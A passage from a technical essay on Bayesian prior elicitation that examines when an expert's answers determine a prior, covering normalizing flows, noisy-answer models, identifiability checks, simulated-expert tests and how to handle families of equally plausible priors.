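| Outcome in group 3 | 0.76 | 1.48 | 2.22 |
| R² | 0.07 | 0.23 | 0.61 |

R² gets a weight of 10 and the other answers a weight of 1, because R² can only vary between 0 and 1. Five runs settled on nearly the same values for almost all the hyperparameters. The model can't exactly match the expert's answers for group 1, although Bockting and Bürkner call the match perfect. Its predictions for that group are symmetric, but the expert's lower quartile is 0.58 below the median and the upper quartile is 0.67 above it. The misfit is only a few hundredths, too small to see on a plot.

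The program had some difficulty with the standard deviation of β₁, probably because the spread of outcomes differs so little between the two groups. Outcomes in group 2 are more spread out only because of the uncertainty about β₁, and the gap between the outer quartiles is 1.35 for group 2 and 1.25 for group 1. Real experts can't place quartiles to within 0.05, yet moving each outer quartile for group 2 inwards by that much would have made the answers imply no uncertainty about β₁.

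### Priors without a standard shape

Those five runs agreed partly because the analyst required normal priors. A normalizing flow removes that restriction. It is a distribution made by drawing numbers from a simple distribution, usually a standard normal, and passing them through an adjustable, invertible function.

The lognormal prior for repair costs is about the simplest example. Draw u from a standard normal and set θ = exp(0.51 + 0.74u). This has two adjustable numbers. A flow replaces the formula with neural networks, whose weights take the place of the hyperparameters. If g is the function that turns θ back into u, the prior density is

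p(θ) = p(u = g(θ)) × |det g′(θ)|

The last factor corrects for the stretching and squeezing of the scale.

Bockting and colleagues build their flows from coupling layers. With two parameters, such a layer can leave the first draw alone and shift and stretch the second by amounts that depend on the first:

θ₁ = u₁

θ₂ = t(u₁) + s(u₁) × u₂

Neural networks compute t and s, with s always positive. The layer is easy to reverse because u₁ can be recovered from θ₁ and determines the shift and stretch to undo. Stacking several layers can produce very complicated joint priors, including ones in which the parameters depend on each other.

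Their flow for a model with only two parameters has 202,776 adjustable weights, and the one for a four-parameter regression has 205,872. The flows are less flexible than these counts suggest, because many settings of the weights produce the same prior. But a flow can still take far more shapes than a normal curve, and the expert's answers rule out few of them.

Bockting and Bürkner refitted the three-group example with a flow, using the same expert answers. The priors from five runs again reproduced the answers and had similar centres, but their widths differed. The answers had seemed to determine the widths only because the analyst had assumed a shape for the priors. This is a strong reason to distrust similar results across runs when they all use the same standard distribution.

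The flow also needs to know how the parameters are related. Suppose the standard deviation of β₀ is 2, and the answers for group 2 imply that the variance of β₀ + β₁ is 5. That variance is

2² + s₁² + 2 × ρ × 2 × s₁

where s₁ is the standard deviation of β₁ and ρ is its correlation with β₀. If ρ is 0, s₁ must be 1. If ρ is −0.5, s₁ must be about 2.4. Both priors give the same predictions for group 2, although one is much less certain about the difference between the groups.

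In their simulations, Bockting and colleagues therefore supply the correlations as if the expert had stated them. They admit that asking an expert for these numbers would be unreasonable in most cases. Four parameters have six correlations and ten have 45, and each concerns quantities that the expert may never have thought about. In the three-group model, it would be easier to ask how far the average of group 2 is likely to exceed that of group 1. This difference is β₁, so the answer gives s₁, and ρ follows. For models without such a difference, Bockting and colleagues point to a 2024 method by Mikkola, Acerbi and Klami that learns a joint prior from an expert's comparisons or rankings.

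A prior can have the correct correlations and still not match the expert's beliefs. If t is zero in the coupling layer above and s grows with the size of u₁, the two parameters have zero correlation, but θ₂ is much more uncertain when θ₁ is extreme. An expert who considers the parameters independent would reject this prior, even though it satisfies a requirement of zero correlation.

A flow is therefore more useful for finding what an expert's answers don't determine than for producing a prior to use. A standard distribution is more practical when the expert can give only a few answers, provided the analyst remembers how much of the result comes from the choice of distribution.

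### Allowing for rough answers

Bockting and colleagues' search takes the expert's numbers at face value, and they list this as a gap to fill. *Flexible Prior Elicitation via the Prior Predictive Distribution* had already offered one way to fill it. Hartmann and colleagues treat the expert's probabilities for the different categories of outcome as noisy readings of the ones the model implies, using a Dirichlet distribution, which is a distribution over lists of probabilities that add up to one. If the model implies a probability P for a category, the expert's stated probability has mean P and variance

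P(1 − P) / (α + 1)

The program looks for the hyperparameters, and usually the α, that make the expert's statements most probable. A larger α means less noise. With α = 100, the error has a standard deviation of 0.04 when P is 0.20 and 0.01 when P is 0.01. The errors shrink for small probabilities, unlike the additive errors in the Gaussian process model.

The estimate of α also serves as a measure of fit, so a low α alone doesn't show whether the expert's answers are erratic or the expert is perfectly consistent and the model is wrong. The method also returns only the best set of hyperparameters, although a noisy expert is a good reason to keep every set that explains the answers almost as well.

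Hartmann and colleagues tried the method on five doctoral students in computer science, using a model of how boys grow:

height at age t = h₁ − 2(h₁ − h*) / (exp(s₀(t − t*)) + exp(s₁(t − t*)))

Here h₁ is adult height and h* is height at age t*, around the growth spurt, while s₀ and s₁ control the speed of growth. The students gave six probabilities for heights at each of four ages, from birth to 17.5 years. For comparison, they also answered questions about the parameters directly. The published results for one student look like this, beside values from a fit to real growth data:

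| Parameter | Fit to data | Prior mean, questions about heights | Prior mean, questions about parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult height h₁ (cm) | 174.6 | 174.5 | 176.2 |
| Height h* (cm) | 162.9 | 162.8 | 129.1 |
| Age t* (years) | 14.6 | 13.4 | 12.5 |
| s₀ | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1.2 |
| s₁ | 1.2 | 3.3 | 1.2 |

Questions about heights did better than the direct approach on four of the five parameters, and all the students said they were more comfortable answering them. The direct approach matched s₁, but probably by luck, since this student's priors for s₀ and s₁ had the same mean.

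The widths of the priors are less encouraging. The height-based prior for t* has a standard deviation of only 0.1 years, and the value from the data is 12 standard deviations from its mean. The direct prior has a worse mean, but its standard deviation is about 0.75 years, so the same value is less than three standard deviations away. A student who knows roughly how tall boys are can't know the age of the growth spurt to within weeks. As in the school example, the program may have attributed most of the spread in heights to noise and left too little for the parameters. This student's α was also low, at 6.9, which means that where the model implies a probability of 0.20, the student's stated probability would typically be off by about 0.14.

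### Faithful, unique and replicable

Manderson and Goudie distinguish three properties that can be easy to confuse when the loss is low. A prior is faithful if it reproduces the distribution of outcomes the expert described. It is unique if no other prior is equally faithful. A procedure is replicable if independent runs with the same target give the same prior.

If two runs return different priors, the analyst should first compare their losses. Different losses suggest that at least one search stopped too early, and more computing may help. If the losses are the same, both priors probably belong to the family that fits the expert's answers, and more computing won't help the analyst choose between them.

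Their method needs a complete target distribution for the outcomes, which they suggest getting by fitting a standard curve to a few of the expert's quantiles. The analyst's choice of curve therefore shapes the target before the search for a prior begins. The program then compares the cumulative probabilities under the target, T(y), with those implied by the prior, P(y). One measure averages the squared gap, (P − T)². Another divides the squared gap by T(1 − T) before averaging, so a gap where T is 0.01 counts about 25 times as much as the same gap at the median. If a prior can match the target exactly, the two measures give the same best fit. Otherwise, the second gives more weight to the tails.

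Their first example is a survival model in which some patients are cured. The target says that 5% of patients never have the event, and that the rest have it at times with a lognormal distribution whose median is about 3, long before follow-up ends at around 21. For an uncured patient with covariates x (characteristics such as age), the probability of getting past time t without the event is

exp(−t^γ × exp(β₀ + xβ))

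The shape γ controls how the risk changes over time, β₀ sets its general level, and β holds the effects of four covariates. Manderson and Goudie simulated 50 patients and searched for priors on γ, β₀, β and the share of cured patients. Together, these priors have more than a dozen hyperparameters.

Every run reproduced the target closely, with almost the same loss. But the priors for γ and β₀ varied between runs, and further calculation showed that only the product γ·exp(β₀) was uniquely determined. In this model, that product is the rate of events at time 1 for an uncured patient with average covariates. The analyst could not have told from the quality of the fit that the two parameters were individually so uncertain.

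When fit was the only criterion, the program consistently put nearly all the prior probability for the regression effects β close to zero. An analyst who used this prior would start out almost certain that none of the covariates affects survival.

The target probably caused this. An expert who thinks that a covariate matters, but doesn't know in which direction, should be less certain about patients with unusual values of it. But the target had practically the same spread for all 50 patients, which only effects near zero can reproduce. The runs therefore consistently produced near-zero effects, which few experts would accept. Adding a preference for wider priors allowed larger effects and brought the values of γ closer together, but the priors still weren't unique.

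A unique prior is also of little use if it doesn't faithfully represent the expert's beliefs. In the earlier regression with a target for R², the normal prior's main hyperparameter was very consistent between runs, but the prior matched the targets poorly. The most flexible of the three priors usually matched best but varied most between runs, so an analyst who judged the priors by their stability would have picked the one that represented the expert worst.

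Manderson and Goudie also returned to the growth model, with target distributions for height at ages 2, 8, 13 and 18. Over 30 runs, the program found two priors with similar losses for h*, the height around the growth spurt. A slightly later spurt at a slightly greater height gives nearly the same growth curve, which may be why the targets were not enough to determine a single prior. Manderson and Goudie caution that an imperfect search could explain some of the variation.

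Neither prior fully matched the targets. Heights vary much less at age 2 than later, and the model apparently couldn't match all four targets at once. So there may be no prior that matches exactly, and the analyst has to decide how much misfit to allow. For one child whose measurements contained little information, the posterior depended strongly on the choice of prior.

They also plotted the growth curves implied by the priors that Hartmann and colleagues obtained from five students, and judged all five implausible in both shape and width. They thought the priors probably didn't reflect what the students said, but couldn't check because the students' answers weren't published.

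### Keeping a set of solutions

Engineers have a similar problem when they know how a system performs but not how its parts behave. *Leveraging System-Level Observations to Inform Bayesian Learning of Model Parameters* (Gerasimou and Zhao, 2026) presents a method called EPIK for this case. One example is a robot that positions itself, tries to pick a fruit, and after a failure either tries again or gives up. From 200 earlier missions, the engineers know that about 80% succeed and that a mission takes 4.75 seconds on average.

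Let p be the probability that the robot positions itself correctly, x₁ the probability that a pick fails, and x₂ the probability that it then tries again. Positioning takes one second, picking two and deciding three, so

probability of success = p(1 − x₁) / (1 − p x₁ x₂)

average time = (1 + 2p + 3p x₁) / (1 − p x₁ x₂)

If the engineers know that p is 0.9, the two averages give x₁ = 0.32 and x₂ = 0.81. If they don't know p, many combinations fit. All three rows below give a success rate of 80% and a time of 4.75 seconds. The last column shows the average energy use if each operation costs one unit:

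| Correct positioning, p | Failed pick, x₁ | New attempt, x₂ | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.32 | 0.81 | 2.840 |
| 0.95 | 0.32 | 0.64 | 2.806 |
| 1.00 | 0.33 | 0.49 | 2.775 |

Across all the combinations that fit, the probability of a new attempt ranges from 0.49 to 1, while the energy ranges only from 2.775 to 2.875. The two averages therefore provide nearly enough information to size the battery, but far too little to improve the robot's decisions.

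EPIK works with whole distributions instead of averages. It represents the engineers' knowledge of the success rate as a beta distribution with a mean of 0.8 and the weight of 200 missions, then searches for priors on the unknown probabilities that reproduce this distribution. It measures the mismatch for success and for time separately, so it needs no weights to combine them. It keeps each prior it finds unless another has a smaller mismatch on one measure and no larger mismatch on the other. The priors it keeps form a Pareto set, which Gerasimou and Zhao call the "family of admissible priors". They say that none of its members is the absolute ground truth.

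That is a sensible attitude, but the priors in a Pareto set do not all fit equally well. Some match the success rate closely and the time badly, while others do the reverse. When p, x₁ and x₂ were all unknown, the mismatch on success exceeded 6 for some priors, while a good compromise had a total mismatch of about 0.27 across both answers. An engineer would probably reject the worst of these priors.

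The Pareto set can also be too small. If one prior matched both answers perfectly, it would displace all the imperfect ones. The set may therefore be small because the expert's answers are compatible with each other, even if they don't determine the prior. The analyst has to search deliberately for other perfect matches, like the rows in the table.

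## How can one check whether the elicited statistics are informative enough?

An analyst can carry out many of the checks before meeting the expert, since they require only the model and the planned questions. In their paper on normalizing flows, Bockting and colleagues recommend a sensitivity analysis, a trial with a simulated expert, and repeated fits from different starting points, followed by a discussion of the results with the real expert. They want a set of equally plausible priors rather than a single one, and the checks should show whether that set is still too large. All of these checks can miss something important, so the analyst should also test whether the conclusion changes across the priors in the set.

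### Changing one hyperparameter at a time

For a sensitivity analysis, the analyst needs the model, the planned questions and a rough guess at the prior. The computer changes one hyperparameter with the others fixed, simulates new outcomes, and recalculates every statistic the expert will have to state. A statistic that doesn't change provides no information about that hyperparameter. If none of them change, the expert's answers can't determine it, and the analyst needs a different question.

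The school model passes this test even though it shouldn't. Suppose the guess is τ = 6 for the uncertainty about the school's average and σ = 8 for the variation between pupils. The 95% quantile of a pupil's mark is then 66.4. Raising τ to 7 moves it to 67.5, and raising σ to 9 moves it to 67.8, so both hyperparameters pass because both affect the answers. But if τ rises to 7 while σ falls to 7.14, every quantile stays the same.

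A failure is therefore much more informative than a pass. The analysis can also show that some hyperparameters will be harder to learn than others. In the regression with three groups, for example, the intercept affects the answers for every group, but each slope (the gap between one group and the first) affects the outcomes of only one. Bockting and colleagues correctly expected the slopes to be harder to learn for this reason.

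### Changing all of them together

To catch the problem in the school model, the analyst can calculate how fast each statistic changes with each unknown and put the results in a matrix. At τ = 6 and σ = 8, the matrix is:

| Elicited statistic | Centre of the prior | τ | σ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% quantile | 1 | −0.99 | −1.32 |
| Median | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 95% quantile | 1 | 0.99 | 1.32 |

The last column is 4/3 times the one before it, so it adds no information. The rank of a matrix is the number of columns left after removing, one at a time, any column that is a linear combination of the remaining ones. Here the rank is 2, but there are three unknowns, so one combination of them is not identified.

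The matrix also shows which combination it is. If τ rises by 0.08 and σ falls by 0.06, the change in the 95% quantile is

0.08 × 0.99 − 0.06 × 1.32 = 0

and the other two quantiles don't change either. Larger changes have to follow the quarter circle from the earlier example. Asking for more quantiles adds rows to the matrix, but in each new row the last entry is again 4/3 times the one before it, so the rank stays at 2.

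A question about R², the share of the variance that comes from differences between schools, adds the row (0, 0.077, −0.058) and raises the rank to 3, so the statistics now pass the rank check. But the same small step, with τ up by 0.08 and σ down by 0.06, changes R² by only about 0.01. If the inspector's answer could be off by 0.1, τ could be off by about 0.8. Full rank therefore means that exact answers would determine the hyperparameters, but one also has to look at the size of the change to see how accurate the answers must be.

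In a larger model, singular value decomposition, a standard routine, finds the directions in which the statistics change least. This should take little extra computation, because programs that fit priors by gradient descent already compute similar derivatives. It would be sensible to add this step to Bockting and colleagues' workflow, which varies hyperparameters only one at a time. Manderson and Goudie got the same kind of result after fitting their survival model, when they calculated that it determined only the product γ·exp(β₀).

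The rank test covers only small changes around the analyst's guess, so a very different prior could still match the same answers. It also covers only priors of the chosen shape. For a normalizing flow, testing the weights is useless because the rank can't exceed the number of answers, and the three-group model has 26 answers and more than 200,000 weights. The analyst would have to look at features of the prior instead, such as its means and standard deviations.

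### A simulated expert

The next check uses an oracle, a simulated expert whose prior the analyst invents. The analyst generates the answers this expert would give and passes only those answers to the fitting program. Bockting and colleagues generated each set of answers from 10,000 parameter values drawn from the invented prior.

The program is given only the answers, so it can match them exactly and still return a prior that differs from the invented one. Suppose the oracle has τ = 6 and σ = 8, and the program returns τ = 8 and σ = 6 with zero loss. The problem is then in the questions, which can't distinguish between the two priors, and not in the program.

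Another run can help distinguish these two kinds of failure. Bockting and colleagues repeated all their studies with the parameters themselves as the target quantities, which gives the program complete information. If it still can't recover the invented prior, something is wrong with the program or its settings.

The test is much easier to pass with an oracle than with a real expert, because an oracle's answers are consistent and precise. They also come from the analyst's own model, so some prior is sure to match them. The analyst can make the test more realistic by rounding the answers, or adding errors of the size a real expert might make, and then refitting the prior. If the prior changes a lot, a real expert's answers won't determine it.

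It makes sense to try several oracles that cover the range of beliefs the expert might have, because the same questions can work for one prior and fail for another. Few models are as simple as the school model, where an imagined pupil's mark separates τ from σ equally well wherever the prior is centred.

### Repeated runs, once they have finished

The analyst then fits the same answers many times with different random seeds, which change the starting values and the simulated draws. If the runs return clearly different priors with the same low loss, the answers don't determine the prior.

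Before comparing the priors, the analyst must check that the runs have finished, because an unfinished search can look like non-uniqueness. Bockting and colleagues fit a straight line to the last 100 loss values in each run. A slope near zero suggests that the search has stopped improving. They then inspect the five runs with the steepest slopes by eye, assuming that if these have settled, the others have too. In one study, the loss was still falling slightly in the worst runs, but the means and standard deviations of the priors had levelled off, so they concluded that more steps would make little difference.

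A flat loss doesn't guarantee a good fit, since a search can also get stuck at a bad solution. Bockting and Bürkner recommend comparing the expert's statistics with the fitted ones on their original scale, because a gap of, say, half a mark in a quartile is much easier to judge than a loss of 0.02.

They also recommend watching the hyperparameters during the search. If these keep moving, the step size may be wrong or the answers may contain too little information, and the loss can help distinguish the two. If the loss also fluctuates, the steps are probably too large. If it stays near zero while τ and σ drift in opposite directions, the search is probably moving among priors that fit equally well.

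If every run settles at a loss well above zero, more questions are unlikely to help, because the answers may conflict or the chosen shape of prior may be too rigid. Gerasimou and Zhao use their Pareto set to detect such conflicts. If no prior matches both the success rate and the average mission time, the set contains only compromises between the two, and the engineers should go back to the original figures.

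### Four simulation studies

Bockting and colleagues tested the whole procedure on four oracles, with 30 runs for each. A typical run took 7 to 14 minutes on a laptop. The oracle gave each correlation between parameters as a single number, and gave five quantiles (5%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 95%) for every other target quantity.

The first study used a binomial regression, in which the number of successes in 30 trials depends on a predictor. The oracle described the number of successes at two values of the predictor. The other three studies used the regression with three groups, and the oracle described the outcomes in each group as well as R². The fitted priors came from normalizing flows.

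| Model | Oracle's prior | Agreement between the 30 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Binomial | Independent normals | Nearly identical priors |
| Three groups | Independent normals for the intercept and slopes | Similar for the intercept and noise, clearly different for both slopes |
| Three groups | As above, but with skewed priors for the slopes | Fairly similar, with more variation for the slopes |
| Three groups | Correlated normals for the intercept and slopes | Fairly similar, except for the second slope |

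The fitted priors reproduced the oracle's statistics well in all four studies, so poor fit doesn't explain the differences between runs. Most of these differences can be explained with simple arithmetic.

In the second study, the standard deviation is 2.5 for the intercept and 0.8 for the second slope, and the standard deviation of the noise averages 2.5. The variance of an outcome in the third group is then

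13.75 + s²

where s is the standard deviation of the second slope. With s = 0.8, the 95% quantile is only about 0.14 higher than it would be with s = 0. With 10,000 simulated outcomes, chance alone moves that quantile by about 0.08. So even the oracle could barely express how uncertain it was about this slope, and a human expert would have no hope of doing so with these questions.

In the fourth study, the second slope has a correlation of −0.3 with the intercept, and the variance becomes

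13.75 + s² − 1.5 s

This has its minimum at s = 0.75, close to the oracle's value of 0.8. It changes little near the minimum, so any s from 0.4 to 1.1 gives outcomes whose 95% quantiles differ by less than 0.03. For the first slope, the correlation is +0.3, and the extra term is +1.5s instead. The variance then rises steadily with s, which probably explains why the runs agreed much better about that slope.

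In the third study, Bockting and colleagues expected the priors to vary more than in the second, because the sensitivity analysis had suggested that the answers couldn't separate the variance of the slopes from their skewness. Instead the priors varied less, and the runs recovered the skewness. But the skewed priors were also much wider than the normal ones they replaced. The standard deviation rose from 1.3 to about 3.2 for the first slope and from 0.8 to about 2.0 for the second. This gave the slopes a much larger effect on the outcomes and made them easier to learn, so the comparison doesn't show that skewed priors are easier to learn in general.

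The three-group studies all used the same model and questions, but whether the answers determined the slopes depended on what the oracle believed. This is the main reason to try more than one oracle.

### Why agreement between runs is weak evidence

In the binomial study, the oracle gave ten quantiles and one correlation. These eleven numbers can't determine the shape of a joint distribution for two parameters, so many different priors must fit them equally well. Bockting and colleagues therefore go too far when they conclude that the answers were informative enough to effectively identify the model.

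The runs probably agreed because they all searched in the same way. Each one started with a normal distribution and reshaped it until the answers matched, so nothing in the search favored an oddly shaped prior. The oracle's own priors were also normal, so this tendency to stay close to a normal shape looked like success.

The oracle's precision also helped. In the binomial study, doubling the standard deviation of the intercept from 0.1 to 0.2 moves the 95% quantile at the lower predictor value by only about a third of a success. An expert who answers in whole numbers couldn't reliably report a difference that small.

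The same thing can happen in the school model. Suppose every run starts with τ and σ somewhere between 4 and 6, and increases both by equal amounts until the loss is zero. Every run will end with τ between 6 and 8. After a pupil scores 70, the estimates of the school's average from these runs will range from 57.2 to 62.8, although every τ from 0 to 10 fits the answers and the full range of estimates is 50 to 70. An analyst who sees only the runs might wrongly conclude that the answers are reasonably informative.

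Manderson and Goudie's survival model is a real example. Repeated runs of the search found regression effects near zero, but the effects were larger when the search also favoured wider priors.

Running the search with more seeds helps only a little. If each run has a 5% chance of finding a particular solution, there is a 21% chance that 30 runs will all miss it. More runs also won't reveal a solution that the search cannot find, even if the expert would consider it perfectly plausible.

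It is better to search deliberately for priors that fit the expert's answers but disagree with each other. After finding one good fit, the analyst can run the program again with a reward for a large τ, and then with a reward for a small one, while requiring the loss to stay near zero. In the school model, these two runs would reveal almost the whole range from 0 to 10, which 30 ordinary runs might miss. The analyst can do the same for any other feature of the prior that matters for the conclusion, such as a tail probability or a correlation.

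If the runs have converged, differences between them are therefore strong evidence that the expert's answers are not informative enough. Agreement between runs is much weaker evidence that the answers are informative enough.

### Warning signs

Some fitted priors look suspicious on their own, such as one whose variance is close to zero. In the school model, τ = 0 and σ = 10 match the inspector's three quantiles exactly. An analyst who used this prior would start out certain that the school's average was 50, and no number of pupils' marks could change that.

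A very narrow prior can be correct, because some experts know a quantity precisely. The analyst can ask the inspector whether an average of 52 would astonish her. If it wouldn't, the narrowness came from the program. Other warning signs include several peaks that the expert never mentioned and hyperparameters at the edge of the program's search range.

Real data can also reveal problems. Manderson and Goudie used each of their priors to compute a separate posterior for each of 93 children from the child's growth records. They recorded how often Stan, a widely used program for sampling from posteriors, gave a warning. A flat prior caused the most warnings. Priors fitted to separate height distributions for four ages caused fewer than priors fitted to one distribution for all ages combined, which suggests that the extra detail was useful. They point out that a warning clearly indicates a problem,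 but the absence of one doesn't prove that the model behaves well.

If a variance collapses, the analyst should first try asking the expert another question. Adding a preference for wider priors to the loss may also give a more sensible prior, but the extra width then comes from the analyst's rule and not from the expert, and the analyst should say so.

### Showing the expert something new

When the expert is available, the analyst can work out what the fitted prior implies about a quantity that wasn't used in the fitting, and ask the expert whether it sounds right. Software can automate this. Penn's program, for instance, prints the 95% interval implied by a stated mean and standard deviation, and an expert with no intuition for standard deviations may still object to the interval.

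This check can expose a bad prior that fits well. When Manderson and Goudie used a single distribution for the heights of people aged 2 to 18, most of the fitted priors matched it reasonably well. But they implied odd growth curves, in which children reached an adult height of around 155 cm too young. A parent could have spotted this mistake, which did not show up in the loss. The distribution of heights across all ages contained no information about how any one child grows.

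A new statement is a useful test only if the priors in the family differ on it. The inspector would probably agree that the upper quartile of a pupil's mark is 56.7, but every prior on the quarter circle gives that value, so her agreement wouldn't narrow the family. Before showing the expert a statement, the analyst should calculate it for several members of the family to check that they differ.

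Imagined data are often suitable for this check. *Priors from Envisioned Posterior Judgments* fits the prior to the expert's reactions to possible trial results, choosing the prior whose posteriors come closest to those reactions. The analyst could leave one or two reactions out of the fit and check whether the fitted prior predicts them.

An expert who has spent an afternoon answering questions may also become too agreeable and accept whatever the screen shows. To reduce this risk, the analyst can show two versions, for example the growth curves from two priors that fit equally well, and ask which is more believable. If the expert rejects one, the analyst removes that prior from the family, and otherwise keeps both.

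### Does the conclusion change?

All these checks concern the prior, but the analyst usually wants to estimate something or make a decision. Even a small family can contain priors that lead to opposite decisions, while the priors in a very large family may all lead to the same estimate or decision.

Suppose the education authority will send extra teachers to the school if its average is more likely than not to be below 45. The pupil has scored 70. Among the priors on the quarter circle, the largest posterior probability of an average below 45 is 1.3%, at τ = 4.1. The inspector's answers do not narrow down τ at all, but they are informative enough for this decision because no prior in the family would justify sending teachers.

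The analyst will often want to know this before the pupil sits the exam, while there is still time for more questions. The posterior mean is 50 + R² × (y − 50), where y is the pupil's mark, and the posterior is a normal distribution. The authority therefore sends teachers if

y < 50 − 5 / R²

With τ = 6, R² is 0.36 and the limit is 36.1. With τ = 8, R² is 0.64 and the limit is 42.2. The two priors lead to different decisions if the mark falls between these limits. Both priors imply the same distribution of marks, so the probability of such a mark is 14% under either one.

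For the whole quarter circle, the probability is 31%, because any mark below 45 justifies sending teachers under some priors and not under others. This figure is more useful than a range for τ because it shows how often the gap in the inspector's answers would affect the decision. For a complicated model, the analyst can obtain this probability by simulating data sets and finding the fraction for which the decision differs between priors in the family.

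The result depends on which priors the analyst includes. The quarter circle contains only normal priors centred on 50. If the analyst allows every prior that matches the answers, the posterior range may never become narrow, however many questions the expert answers. In a 2015 update on their work, Owhadi and Scovel write that a finite-dimensional family gives robust conclusions, but that if finitely many constraints are the only restriction on the prior, then under general conditions the posterior bounds are as wide as they can be.

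Some restriction on the shape is usually necessary, and the expert should have a say in it. Falconer and colleagues note that it is difficult to decide how large the class of priors should be, because this requires a measure of the uncertainty in the elicitation itself. One option is to ask for ranges instead of single numbers. *Robust Bayesian methods using amortized simulation-based inference* (2025) describes a method by Rinderknecht and colleagues in which the expert gives intervals for probabilities and quantiles. To rule out absurd priors, the analyst chooses standard shapes for a lower and an upper bound on the prior density, and then finds the smallest class that is consistent with the expert's intervals. Wider intervals give a larger class. The method is designed for one parameter at a time, and eliciting ranges for several parameters together is much harder.

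### Choosing the next question

If the conclusion does change, the analyst needs a question that will narrow the range. Berger suggested in *An Overview of Robust Bayesian Analysis* (1994) that the range of posterior results could itself guide the questioning. Moreno and colleagues turned this idea into a procedure for quantiles:

1. Calculate the posterior range when the prior may be wrong in every interval between the stated quantiles.
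2. Repeat the calculation with errors allowed in only one interval at a time.
3. Choose the interval that gives the widest range on its own.
4. Find the point within it where a new quantile would reduce the overall range most, and ask the expert about that point.

In the earlier example, with an observation of 1, errors in the middle interval alone give the full range of 0.14. Errors in the lower tail alone give a range of 0.01, and errors in the upper tail alone give 0.02, so the procedure selects the middle interval.

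The best new point is zero, which reduces the range to about 0.08. Of the four resulting intervals, the one just below zero has the most influence, with a range of 0.04 on its own, so the procedure would put the next question there.

The predicted reduction assumes that the expert's answer agrees with the fitted prior, which puts a quarter of the probability between −0.954 and zero. If the expert gives a very different number, the analyst has to refit the prior and start again. The question is still worth asking, because the analyst needs to know about such a disagreement.

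The analyst can choose this question before seeing the data. Moreno and colleagues tried four observations, from 0 to 1.5, and each time the middle interval had the most influence and zero was the best new point. Imagined data would therefore have led the analyst to the same question.

The same approach works for questions about outcomes. The analyst calculates the answer each prior in the family implies, and looks for a question where these answers differ by much more than the expert's likely error. In the school model, another quantile of a single mark is useless because all the priors imply the same answer. The 95% quantile for the average of 25 pupils differs by 5.9 marks between τ = 6 and τ = 9.8. The median for the next pupil's mark, after one pupil has scored 70, differs by 12 marks. If the inspector's error were about the same for both questions, the second would distinguish the priors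 about twice as well. But people tend to revise their beliefs too little, so the question about 25 pupils may be the safer choice.

A computer can also choose which question to ask. Mikkola and colleagues describe a method by Daee and colleagues for regressions, in which the expert judges the parameters' values or relevance. The program calculates how much each possible answer would change its predictions for new data, and asks the question with the largest expected change. This focuses the questions on the goal of the analysis, but the program needs a single starting prior and a model of the expert's errors. If either is wrong, it may choose a poor question.

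A small change in which values an expert is asked to rate can greatly affect the accuracy of the resulting estimate. Pitcan tested this by using an expert's plausibility ratings to estimate the centre of a normal curve. When 30 values were spread evenly within two standard deviations of the centre, the squared error was 32% lower than when they were drawn at random from the expert's belief. Spreading them over three standard deviations on either side gave no improvement, because the height of the curve that far out hardly depends on where the centre is.

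Pitcan's calculations also show why any method for choosing questions needs a realistic model of how people make mistakes. Without one, the mathematically optimal questions will be ones that nobody can answer. If the expert's error is proportional to the height of the curve, the best values to ask about are infinitely far out in the tails, where the error vanishes. Adding a small error that never vanishes moves the best values back to between 1.1 and 1.6 standard deviations from the centre, depending on the size of that error.

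### When to stop

The best reason to stop asking questions is that every remaining prior leads to the same conclusion, but often the analyst will have to settle for less. Suppose the inspector says that R² is between 0.5 and 0.7. The probability of seeing a mark that leaves the priors disagreeing about extra teachers then falls from 31% to 8%. If another question narrowed R² to between 0.55 and 0.65, it would fall to 4%. Whether that is worth the inspector's time depends on how bad a wrong decision would be and on what else the analyst could do. Looking up the marks of a few more pupils might be quicker and would probably help more.

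The analyst should also stop when the expert's errors are larger than the differences that remain. In Pitcan's examples, the plausibility ratings improve the result only when their relative error is below about 60%. Above that, the analyst would do better to ignore the ratings and use only the expert's example values.

Finally, the expert's belief may be indeterminate. Suppose the inspector has thought about R² and finds 0.5 and 0.7 equally believable. The analyst should then stop eliciting, even if the priors still lead to different decisions for 8% of marks, and report that the decision depends on the prior in those cases.

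## What should be done with a family of equally plausible priors?

When the questioning ends, several priors usually still fit the expert's answers. If they all lead to the same conclusion, the analyst can use any of them. If they don't, the analyst can let the expert reject some, pick one by a rule, average them, or carry the whole family through to the conclusion. Picking and averaging give a single answer but add assumptions the expert never stated. Carrying the whole family through avoids this, but the resulting range of conclusions may be too wide to act on.

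### Letting the expert reject some priors

Bockting and colleagues suggest that the analyst first show the expert the priors from repeated runs, remove those the expert finds implausible, and then choose one of the rest or average them. This leaves the judgement to the person who knows the subject, but the expert can only rule out priors that the search has found.

When an expert rejects a prior, the analyst should treat the rejection as further information about her beliefs. Suppose the school inspector rejects the prior with τ = 9.8 because its σ of 2 implies that pupils at the same school all get nearly the same mark. Her reason rules out every prior with a small σ, including those that no run produced. It would be better to ask her how much marks vary among pupils at the same school, and refit with her answer, than to remove only that prior.

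Bockting and colleagues describe the surviving priors as practically equivalent from the expert's perspective, but these priors can still lead to different decisions, as τ = 6 and τ = 8 did in the extra-teachers example.

### Picking the widest prior

Manderson and Goudie pick by width. If two priors match the target equally well, they prefer the one with the larger variances. For a model with Q parameters, they measure narrowness by

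N(λ) = −(1/Q) × Σ log SD(θ_q)

and choose the hyperparameters λ that minimise

log D(λ) + κ N(λ)

where D is the mismatch with the target and κ is the weight on width.

Doubling every standard deviation lowers N by log 2, so the rule allows a mismatch up to 2^κ times as large. With κ = 0.3, the value used for the survival model, the mismatch can be up to 23% larger. The units of the parameters don't matter, because switching from centimetres to millimetres changes N by the same amount for every prior.

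To choose κ, Manderson and Goudie plot the best available combinations of mismatch and width. They avoid values of κ that lead to either end of the plot and favour those that give similar results in repeated runs. In the survival model, most of the values they tried led to the same solution. In the regression with a target for R², they would have needed 96 separate choices, so they used 0.5 throughout. These criteria make the result easier to reproduce, but they aren't based on what the expert believes, and Manderson and Goudie don't claim they are. They present the preference for width as one way to get a unique prior and say that other properties would also work.

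At best, the extra width reflects the analyst's caution, and sometimes it makes the posterior overconfident. In the school model, the widest prior for the school's average that fits the inspector's answers has τ = 10 and σ = 0. An analyst who used it would treat one pupil's mark as the school's exact average and get the most overconfident posterior in the family. Fixing the prior for the noise, as Manderson and Goudie did in the growth model, avoids this. When they included the noise variance in the rule for the R² regression, the search made the noise variance's prior as spread out as possible.

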